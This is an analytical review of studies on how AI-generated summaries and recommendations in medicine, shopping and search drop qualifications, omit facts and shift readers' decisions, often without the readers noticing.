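Summaries of medical research are closer to what a doctor might use. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines whether ten models dropped qualifications in 4,900 summaries. The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals.

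They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without specifying how many, used the present tense for a study's results, or recommended an action. One trial found that particular weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

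The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, and how many of their summaries did. One prompt asked only for a summary, while the other also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | Not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
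| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are what remains after subtracting the original abstracts that were already generalised. For example, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 generalised summaries, but 20 of the abstracts were generalised too, which leaves 45.

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across the models it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 1.11–3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. A hospital can't rely on adding "be accurate" to a prompt to protect the qualifications in a source.

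Setting the model's temperature to 0, which makes its output less random, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised, but that doesn't prove the rates were equal. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries, 40 contained generalised conclusions, compared with 20 of the 100 abstracts.

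The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high (3.06–7.70) in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Experts writing for other experts are a demanding standard, and a university press office might have generalised more often than they did.

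Some of these changes are more serious than others. One model turned a finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats into a statement that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralisation because it changes the past tense to the present, but few readers would be misled by it. The researchers compared summaries with the original text and did not judge whether the broader claim was justified.

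The newer models in the study, which the researchers tested in March 2025, mostly generalised more than the older ones. One possible reason is that companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) adds that developers may train models to treat scientific sources as reliable, which could make them accept broad scientific claims too readily. Neither explanation is established, but the trend shows that a newer model won't necessarily preserve qualifications better, even if it makes fewer factual errors.

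### AI and clinicians' own summaries

For patient records, most researchers have asked doctors to rate the summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven general practitioners invent 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and a clinician separately summarised each record in about 100 words for a doctor to read before seeing the patient. Three clinicians then rated each summary without being told who had written it.

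GPT-4's summaries were better than clinicians' at including important information but worse at leaving out superfluous information. Raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 40.5% of ratings for GPT-4 and 91.9% for clinicians. Overall, they slightly preferred the clinicians' summaries, rating them 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00.

These two results are connected because a summary that includes more is less likely to miss something, but in 100 words every unimportant detail takes space and attention from an important one. A doctor could see the girl's rising pulse in the summary and still give it little weight if it appeared between her vaccinations and a childhood ear infection.

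Raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. One of GPT-4's inaccuracies made a patient sound sicker than the record showed. GPT-4 wrote that the doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse, but according to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose.

The raters correctly guessed the author about 90% of the time, so any prejudice for or against AI could have affected their scores. The same seven doctors wrote the records and the human summaries and did the ratings, though no doctor did more than one of these tasks for the same patient.

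Not all studies of hospital stays find that AI omits less. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, the model's summaries were more concise but less comprehensive than the physicians'. They averaged 2.91 errors (omissions, inaccuracies and invented statements), compared with 1.82 in the physicians' summaries. Reviewers rated the potential harm of a whole summary as low for both, at 0.84 out of 7 for the model and 0.36 for physicians. Individual errors were about equally harmful in both, so the difference in harm seems to come from the number of errors.

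In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested drafts after a doctor had edited them, which is closer to how hospitals would use them. Some of the team worked for Epic, which makes the software. Ten trainee doctors each had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary of the hospital stay. Senior doctors then compared edited AI summaries with edited physician summaries for 100 admissions.

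The senior doctors considered the AI summaries more complete but found more confabulations (invented and erroneous statements) in them. Of 200 comparisons, the physician's version had fewer confabulations in 52, the AI's version had fewer in 19, and the two did not differ in 129. Most of the differences were slight. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the trainees didn't know the patients and had little time, which may have kept them from spotting subtle errors.

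Many of the errors concerned the order of events because of the software's design. Its models could not take in a whole record at once, so it summarised each note, combined the notes into daily summaries, and then summarised the differences between one day and the next. Each step could lose the detail that showed what came first. For the injured girl, reversing the order of two accurate readings could make a rising pulse look like a falling one. Small and colleagues expect newer models, which can read much longer texts, to avoid this problem.

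*Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* also reports problems with timing, in a study of 20 children's orthopaedic histories. Three evaluators gave the human summaries an average of 5.2 and ChatGPT-4o's 4.5. The AI scored lower on the consistency of times and places, but the widest gap was in describing the accident. How an accident happened can matter as much as any measurement. If a summary of the girl's record shortened "fell onto the handlebars" to "fell off her bicycle", it would be true but would omit the best reason to suspect an abdominal injury.

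Physicians' summaries are a modest standard. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which conventional discharge reports were often incomplete or late. But Shemtob's clinicians wrote their summaries for a study, after workshops on how to write them, so they may have taken more care than usual. The conflicting results on omissions may therefore reflect differences in the human summaries as well as in the AI.

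### How often clinical summaries leave things out

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, without comparing them with human-written summaries. Of these, 47% omitted clinically relevant information, 42% contained hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 10% contained inaccuracies. Only 33% had no errors. Some hallucinations involved details blacked out in the original notes, which would not be blacked out in normal use. The potential for harm was low, averaging 0.57 out of 7.

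Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. The reviewers coded 46 comments as reporting missing information and five as reporting hallucinated or erroneous information. One of those five concerned a summary that described a narrowed heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiologist's note described it as "severe". The change weakened the wording and was also a factual error, because doctors use these words as grades that guide treatment.

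The software in that study ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only a small amount of text, sometimes just two notes, so some omissions came from notes it never received. In other cases, the missing fact was in a note it had summarised. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. The counts come from voluntary comments and are not error rates, and physicians would have missed some omissions.

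Kahl and colleagues also cite a study of 450 clinical notes with much lower rates, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations. These may be rates per statement rather than per summary. If each statement in a 20-statement summary had an independent 3% chance of a fault, the summary would have at least one fault about 46% of the time. Rates of 3% and 47% may therefore describe software of similar quality, and an omission rate means little unless researchers state what they counted.

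Stanford researchers tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in everyday hospital work. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the ten-week pilot, reported in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Each morning in late summer 2025, 11 physicians on one hospital unit received draft summaries of their patients' stays and could use or ignore the drafts. They used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges.

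Physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They considered 88 to have no potential for harm if left unedited, and one likely to cause moderate harm. That summary correctly reported that a patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and started oral ones. It left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral drugs were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Without those facts, the next doctor could have thought the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided the summary posed no risk.

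The way the software builds a summary may help explain why omissions outnumbered hallucinations. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the software writes a first draft from the admission notes and the final progress note, then works through the other notes in order, adding what seems important and tagging the source. Finally, it checks the draft for claims that the notes do not support. This check can catch an invented fever, but it doesn't look for facts the draft should have included.

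The feedback may also make the summaries look better than they were. It covered 40% of the summaries that physicians used but only 7% of those they didn't, and they may have left some unused because they were poor. Omissions appeared in 25 of 100 drafts, but the pilot had no physician-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether the same physicians would have left things out more or less often.

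## Whether a summary's emphasis changes decisions without the reader noticing

Experiments that give people different versions of the same information can show whether its emphasis changes their decisions. Finding out whether readers notice the effect is harder. A doctor might think a summary of an injured girl's record sounds too calm and still worry less after reading it. Or she might see nothing wrong with the summary and make the same decision she would have made without it.

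### Survival and mortality

The classic experiment on wording and medical choices is more than 40 years old and involved no AI. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients live after each treatment, while others read how many die:

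| Of 100 patients | Surgery, survival version | Radiation, survival version | Surgery, mortality version | Radiation, mortality version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of treatment | 90 alive | 100 alive | 10 dead | 0 dead |
| After one year | 68 alive | 77 alive | 32 dead | 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive | 22 alive | 66 dead | 78 dead |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman) reports that in an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, the share who preferred radiation to surgery rose from 18% with survival figures to 44% with mortality figures, though anyone could have converted one version into the other by subtracting from 100. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports a smaller overall gap for the same experiment, with 75% choosing surgery in the survival version and 58% in the mortality version. The two papers probably average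 over different versions of the question, because McNeil and colleagues also varied whether they named the treatments and whether they gave life expectancies instead.

Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for clinic patients. *Puzzle*, a teaching exercise that appears to describe the same study, gives separate figures for doctors, of whom 84% chose surgery in the survival version and 50% in the mortality version. However, it calls them surgeons rather than physicians, and it is a much weaker source than the other two.

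Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. They also suggest why people don't correct for this. Our visual system adjusts for angle and light, so a white circle still looks like a white circle when we see it from a sharp angle in dim light. People make no such automatic adjustment when they read about deaths instead of survivors, so a reader who sees only one version has no reason to suspect that she would have chosen differently had she read the other.

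Macchi and Zulato think many people misread the mortality figures. The 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the 10 during treatment, but a reader could take them as additional deaths. Adding 10, 32 and 66 gives 108 deaths among 100 surgery patients, compared with 101 for radiation, so radiation wrongly appears to save more lives. This mistake doesn't arise with the survival figures, since nobody would add 90 survivors to 68.

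In one test, some students read a mortality version in which 10 patients die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. With this wording, 71.1% chose surgery, almost the same as the 73.3% who chose it in the survival version. With the original wording, 22.2% chose surgery in the mortality version and 64.4% in the survival version.

In a further experiment, 430 people read only about deaths, in one of three formats:

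| Format | Chose surgery | Thought the numbers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals, as in the original | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| Additional deaths ("22 more") | 68.5% | 11.4% |
| Deaths in each interval | 59.1% | 10.7% |

Among those who saw running totals and chose radiation, 45.3% said they chose it for its long-term results, although surgery has the better five-year survival rate. This is good evidence of misreading, but it doesn't show that clear numbers remove the framing effect entirely. Only 45 students saw each version with the clearer wording, so the true gap could be as large as about 20 percentage points. This limit rules out the 42-point gap that the original wording produced in these students, but not the 17-point gap that Macchi and Zulato report for the 1982 experiment.

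The dispute matters for AI summaries because misreading and slant are different problems. If a summary gave the girl's doctor running totals of blood loss, the doctor could misread them even though the summary emphasised nothing, and clearer numbers would fix that.

The effect may also be weaker in real decisions. The people in the 1982 experiment had only a few lines of text about a hypothetical illness. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied 100 patients and physicians deciding on additional therapy for breast cancer. They found no significant association between how physicians framed the outcomes and which treatment patients chose. But the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, so there was little variation to compare, and they may have chosen the framing to suit the patient.

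In one respect, readers can correct for the framing of the survival and mortality figures more easily than for a selective summary. The two figures contain the same information, so an alert reader could convert one into the other with simple arithmetic, but a reader of the girl's prose summary could not calculate the rise in her pulse that it left out.

### The Amazon experiment

One of the most detailed experiments on AI summaries concerns shopping. Amazon summarises a product's customer reviews in a short AI-generated paragraph that begins "Customers say". *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how this paragraph and the reviews themselves affect people's opinions. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

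The 278 participants were US adults recruited online. Each considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they first saw the seller's description. Half then saw the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, while the other half saw the reviews before the summary. After each step, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales.

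The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative. The positive reviews were real four- or five-star reviews, and the negative ones had one or two stars, but participants saw only the text. To make the summaries, the researchers edited Amazon's own paragraph by hand to reverse its judgements. For the camera, the positive version described the autofocus as fast and the menus as smooth, while the negative version described them as slow and clunky. Across the four products, each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews.

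The researchers measured what they call directional influence:

$$\text{directional influence} = (\text{rating after} - \text{rating before}) \times \text{direction}$$

The direction is +1 if the summary or set of reviews is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose someone rates the camera 3, reads a negative summary and lowers the rating to 2. The change is −1, and multiplying it by −1 gives a score of +1, which means the person moved one point towards the summary. If the rating had risen to 4 instead, the score would be −1.

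This score works for summaries because, unlike the weight of advice, it doesn't require a recommended value. It does require a clear direction, which is easy to identify when customers either love or hate a camera. For the girl's record, researchers would first have to decide whether each summary leaned towards giving blood or towards waiting.

On average, a summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction and their intention to buy 0.61 points. But between 46% and 55% of attitude ratings did not change, depending on whether the summary and the reviews agreed, so the people who did move often moved by a full point or more.

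Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, and summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews. The two effects also strengthened each other. This table shows the shifts in attitude that the researchers' statistical model implies for someone with an average earlier rating:

| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
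| Summary after reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

A negative summary that came first therefore had by far the largest effect. This fits earlier research on customer reviews, in which bad reviews affected sales more than good ones. But part of the difference may come from the rating scale. Someone who has just read the seller's description may already rate the camera 4 out of 5, so a positive summary can raise the rating by only one point, while a negative one can lower it by three. The researchers adjusted for earlier ratings, but they assumed that a high rating affects the response to positive and negative summaries in the same way. If people generally become less keen on a product as they read more about it, that would also make the effect of negative summaries look stronger.

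Wang and colleagues found that people sided with the reviews when the AI summary conflicted with them, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When the summary and the reviews agreed, they had about the same influence on attitudes. When they disagreed, the influence of the reviews was 0.67 points higher and that of the summary only 0.08 points higher. Some participants said they trusted people more than AI. Their preference is debatable, since four reviews are a small sample and Amazon's summaries draw on many more.

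The reviews were about equally influential whether people saw them first or second, so order mattered mainly for the summaries. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, but part of the effect has a simpler explanation. A summary adds more information when people have read only an advertisement than when they have just read four customers' opinions. The test also compared how far people's judgements moved after each source, while anchoring concerns where those judgements end up. A participant could move a long way towards an early summary and then all the way back after reading the reviews.

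### Whether shoppers knew what had moved them

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how much they had helped. The reviews had an average rank of 1.33, well ahead of the descriptions at 2.31 and the summaries at 2.36. Wang and colleagues compared these rankings with each person's directional influence scores. For the intention to buy, the rankings matched the scores in 67.4% of cases. In 27.8%, people ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had influenced them more. They ranked the summary above the reviews when the reviews had influenced them more in only 4.8%. The figures for attitudes were similar.

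The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance", meaning that people underestimate how much AI summaries affect them. If they are right, telling people to distrust AI may not help much, because these participants already said they preferred the reviews.

People's rankings were about equally unreliable in both directions. When they ranked the summary above the reviews, they were wrong about 31% of the time (4.8 out of 15.6). When they ranked the reviews higher, they were wrong about 33% of the time (27.8 out of 84.4). They wrongly favoured the reviews in 27.8% of cases and the summary in 4.8%, largely because they ranked the summary higher in only 15.6% of cases.

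Some of these were also probably not mistakes. Suppose someone rates the leash 3, drops to 2 after a negative summary, and stays at 2 after reading four negative reviews. The summary scores +1 for the whole change because it came first, and the reviews score 0. But the person might have dropped to 2 on the reviews alone, and could reasonably find the reviews more helpful than the summary because they confirmed it and added details.

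Participants ranked the three sources by helpfulness, but a person can know that something influenced her without finding it helpful. A shopper might know that a paragraph put her off a camera, but find the reviews more helpful because they told her what was wrong with it. Participants also had to rank the sources against each other, so they could not say that all three were very helpful. They did have some insight into what influenced them, since sources they ranked higher tended to have moved them more (with modest correlations of about 0.22 to 0.25). Wang and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis and present it as exploratory.

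The experiment provides good evidence that a summary can change opinions, but much weaker evidence that people don't notice the change. Its design also limits what it can show about hospital software. The researchers reversed the summaries outright and acknowledge that real ones are more measured. Alessa and colleagues found few complete reversals of tone in AI summaries, so a doctor is more likely to read a summary that softens a symptom or omits a trend than one that contradicts the record. Shoppers choosing a dog leash for an imaginary friend also have much less reason to read carefully than a doctor does.

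The experiment did not include a recommendation such as "Buy this camera", so it can't show whether people are less aware of a summary's influence than of a recommendation's.

### Slanted summaries of public questions

In a larger experiment, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, some had one that emphasised harms, and some had none. The summary appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page.

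The table gives the differences from the group without a summary in standard deviations, so that readers can compare questions with different spreads of answers. A minus sign means people became less favourable.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

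The two summaries left readers' attitudes about half a standard deviation apart, which is a medium-sized difference by the usual conventions of psychology. That difference came from one paragraph on a page of other search results. The effects on what people intended to do were smaller, and only the summary of harms clearly had one. But Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in how strongly the two summaries persuaded people, so the results don't show that only warnings work.

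Placing a summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than placing it in the middle, but had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. The effect on attitudes was small and, when each summary was analysed separately, statistically significant only for the summary of harms.

Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue and on those who trusted AI in general. The first finding suggests that a doctor who already knows a patient well might resist a slanted summary better than one who has just come on duty, although the experiment didn't involve doctors or patient records.

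A summary may influence readers without a deliberate slant. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *PNAS Nexus* that asked chatbots neutral questions about history. Their summaries were factually accurate but still subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions. This case is closer to the problem with the girl's prose summary than the reversed Amazon summaries are.

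Measuring only whether readers change their opinions can also miss a summary's influence. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics. Some saw an AI summary of the main arguments, and others saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages made people conform more to the majority view than reading the comments alone did. The written summaries gave people the mistaken impression that polarised discussions were balanced, so they changed their opinions less.

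In the Amazon experiment, someone whose rating stayed the same scored 0, meaning no influence. Govers and colleagues' finding shows that this can be misleading, because a summary may leave people's views unchanged when the full text would have changed them. A summary of the girl's record that described the signs as "mixed" might have the same effect on her doctor, who would keep waiting, and nothing in the doctor's behaviour would suggest that the summary had influenced the decision.

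The participants who thought these discussions were balanced had evidently not noticed the distortion. This is better evidence of unnoticed influence than a helpfulness ranking, because the researchers could compare people's beliefs about the discussion with its content. However, people who missed the distortion may still have known that the summary was affecting their opinion.

Readers sometimes notice an imbalance, and noticing it doesn't necessarily go with a change of mind. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker or a version of it that had passed from one AI to another about 100 times. The later version contained the same kinds of argument, but readers rated it much less balanced (4.46 out of 7, compared with 6.46 for the original). They also considered safety more important (4.43, compared with 4.00).

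However, their support for hosting the speaker was nearly identical, at 4.71 and 4.84. Perhaps readers discounted a text they could see was one-sided, or already had firm views about free speech. A shift in what people consider important does not show that they will decide differently. A doctor who reads a summary that stresses the girl's pain may worry more about it and still make the same decision about blood.

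### Doctors' reports about AI recommendations

If people are poor judges of what influences them, they may also miss influences other than a summary's emphasis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor read 16 sepsis cases, the first four for practice, and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

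In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses an AI suggested, with or without an explanation listing the five features most important to the AI's classification of the patient. In a fourth condition, they saw a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

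| Added to the patient's data | Average difference in fluid dose from doctors with the data alone |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml an hour (not significant) |
| AI's doses | 90 ml an hour |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 ml an hour |

The results for the other drug followed the same pattern. These are absolute differences, with higher and lower doses both counted, so chance would produce some difference even if a display had no effect.

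The chart of other doctors' doses came closest here to giving information without a recommendation, and it had no clear influence on prescriptions. This doesn't show that descriptions influence doctors less than instructions do, because the chart also differed from the AI's recommendation in other ways. It showed real doses, which were often different from the AI's, and it gave a spread of values instead of one number.

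After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness low, with averages of 2.22 out of 5 for doctors in training and 1.97 for senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the AI's doses when they came with an explanation. Doctors' enthusiasm for AI, measured beforehand, did not significantly predict how closely they followed its suggestions either. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such self-reports are a doubtful way to assess explanations.

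That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that the doctors were unaware of being influenced. Adding an explanation made no measurable difference on average, so a doctor who thought it useless may have been right. The measure of influence was also indirect, because it counted a doctor who would have prescribed the AI's dose anyway as following it closely. And the doctors rated only the explanation, although it was the recommendation that had shifted their prescriptions.

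The shoppers' rankings were at least weakly related to what had influenced them, while the doctors' ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the AI. This difference doesn't show that people are more aware of a summary's influence than of a recommendation's, because Wang and colleagues compared several sources that the same person had used for the same product, while Nagendran and colleagues compared different doctors. Different doctors may mean different things by "3 out of 5", which makes any relationship harder to detect.

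To compare how aware doctors are of the influence of summaries and recommendations, researchers would have to ask them about it directly. They could give some doctors the calm summary of the girl's record, some the more worrying one, and others the recommendation "Give blood" or "Do not give blood". After deciding, each doctor would say whether what they read had made them more likely to give blood, less likely, or neither. If doctors with the calm summary gave blood less often than those with the worrying one, but most in both groups answered "neither", the summaries would have influenced them without their knowledge. If the two recommendations led to an equally large difference in decisions, but most doctors recognised the influence, that would be evidence that a summary's influence is harder to notice than a recommendation's.

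## Whether recommendations make people think again or simply defer

Suppose the injured girl's doctor has decided to wait for a scan when "Give blood" appears on the screen. Miller and other critics of recommendations expect the doctor to drop her plan, or to look only for reasons why the software is right. Mastrianni and colleagues lean towards the opposite view, that the conflict will make her reassess the patient, because some trauma doctors corrected early mistakes after a recommendation contradicted them.

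If the girl does need blood, the doctor may give it whether she defers to the advice or thinks again, so her response to good advice doesn't show which she did. Bad advice can reveal the difference, because a doctor who defers will follow it, while one who thinks again may keep her own plan or come up with a better one. For example, she might have blood brought to the bedside but hold off on the transfusion until after the scan. A study that recorded only whether she followed the advice would count this as rejecting it, although the advice had changed what she did.

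### Three kinds of advice about sepsis

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, looked for in-between responses of this kind. They used software from the project behind *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. The software divides sepsis treatment into 12 combinations of four fluid choices (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove fluid) and three choices about drugs that raise blood pressure (none, one, or several). For each patient, it finds 100 similar past patients, calculates the death rate after each of the 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate.

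This method can make a sign of recovery look like its cause. Doctors stop blood pressure drugs when patients improve, so stopping them can seem safe even for someone who still needs them. The software reduces this problem by comparing patients with similar severity scores, but those scores don't include everything a doctor sees.

The researchers first checked the software against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had given. The advice seemed weakest for the patients whose doctors would most want help. The software's advantage was significantly smaller for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. In both groups the estimates slightly favoured the doctors, although chance could explain that.

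The experiment used six of these complex cases, written up from real records. Each of 228 US critical care physicians decided on treatment for four cases and could then do the other two. One case, picked at random, came without AI advice. For the other cases, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. Some saw a single recommended treatment. Others saw options to consider, the two or three treatments with the lowest estimated risk of death. The rest saw options to avoid, the one to three treatments with the highest risk. The researchers expected the two less prescriptive formats to leave physicians more room for their own judgement and so protect them from bad advice.

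Five senior intensive care physicians, who had not seen the AI's advice, had already rated every treatment for each case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. In at least one case the highest rating was only 5, so an optimal treatment was not always a clearly good one.

| | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
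|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the 31.8% they would have scored by always following it, so they can't have deferred every time. But this doesn't show that the recommendation made them think, because physicians who ignored it completely would also have beaten that score, with about 47%.

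The more informative comparison is between 56.3% and 47.1%. The odds ratio is 1.69 (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58). The interval excludes 1, but it isn't adjusted for the researchers having compared every pair of groups, which makes a chance difference more likely. After they corrected for this, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and neither of the other formats differed significantly from no AI.

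One difference remained significant after the correction. Physicians with a single recommendation chose optimally more often than those with options to avoid, with an odds ratio of 2.08 (1.39–3.12), the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, gave an odds ratio of 1.46 (1.10–1.95) and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

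Other ways of analysing the data favour the recommendation. In a supplementary analysis, Sivaraman and colleagues also counted any treatment rated at least 6 as acceptable and adjusted for the quality of the advice. In that analysis, participants did better with a single recommendation than with no AI (odds ratio 2.26, 1.36–3.74).

Showing physicians which treatments to avoid may have had little effect because they seldom wanted those treatments anyway. Without AI, they chose one in only about 10% of decisions. In the free comments, 23 physicians in this group wrote that they would rather be told what to do than what not to do.

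### Advice adaptation

To find out how physicians had improved on poor advice, the researchers checked whether each decision matched the recommended plan, was next to it on the grid, or was elsewhere. A neighbouring plan differed from the recommended one by one step in either fluids or drugs, but not both.

| | No AI | One recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
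| Chose a neighbouring plan when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Chose a neighbouring plan when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it tended to choose a treatment next to the recommended one on the grid. The researchers call this advice adaptation. In their account, a recommendation that clashes with a physician's plan makes her reassess the patient, and she then moves towards the recommendation without fully accepting it. In the cases with poor advice, treatments next to the recommended one were optimal much more often than those elsewhere on the grid (odds ratio 48.4, 13.6–172.6).

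One case was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection. Her blood pressure was 71/53, which called for treatment. But she was slightly breathless and her lungs crackled, so a lot of fluid could have made her breathing worse. Physicians were 24 percentage points more likely to make a blood pressure drug conditional on her response to fluid when the screen showed a recommendation. The software could not have suggested this, because its grid contained no conditional plans.

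The same experiment also found evidence of deference. Physicians chose the recommended plan more than three times as often when they could see the recommendation, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and bad advice. The other formats had similar effects. When the AI listed poor options to consider, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% without AI. When its list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, the share of physicians choosing a treatment on the list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

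Adaptation may also require less thought than the researchers suggest. The table would show the same pattern if every physician moved one step towards the recommended plan without judging it. In the cases with good advice, nearly half of unaided physicians had already chosen a neighbouring plan, so one step would take them onto the recommended plan and the number of neighbouring choices would fall. In the cases with poor advice, most physicians started further away, so one step would put many of them next to the recommended plan and the number would rise.

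Such a habit would resemble the partial shift towards advice that weight of advice measures. It would have helped here because the best treatments were often next to the bad recommendation. If the best treatment had been in the opposite direction, the habit would have moved physicians away from it.

The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers compared decisions made with and without advice, so they did not see individual physicians change their plans. They also added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result. The rise in neighbouring choices under poor advice was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.09).

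Physicians' own reports support both sides. After each case, they could select from eight ways the AI might have influenced them. Those with a single recommendation were more likely than the others to report that it had given them an initial plan, which sounds like deference, but also that it had made them second-guess their own plan. Of the 158 physicians who wrote comments, seven mentioned thinking harder or re-evaluating the case, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". That feeling might make a physician more careful or more reluctant to disagree.

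None of the formats was a summary. A list of treatments to avoid is less prescriptive than a recommendation, but it still gives advice about treatments instead of describing the patient. Eight physicians wrote that they would have liked the AI to summarise the patient, but the experiment didn't test whether that would have helped them more. The participants were mostly academic specialists who had agreed to join a study about AI, and the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. On easier cases, where the software is more accurate, following it would do less harm and rethinking might not improve decisions.

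### Written explanations of skin diagnoses

Many systems add a written explanation to a recommendation. Like a summary, the explanation includes only some facts about the case, but they are chosen to support the recommendation. The explanation could help a reader spot a bad recommendation or make it more convincing.

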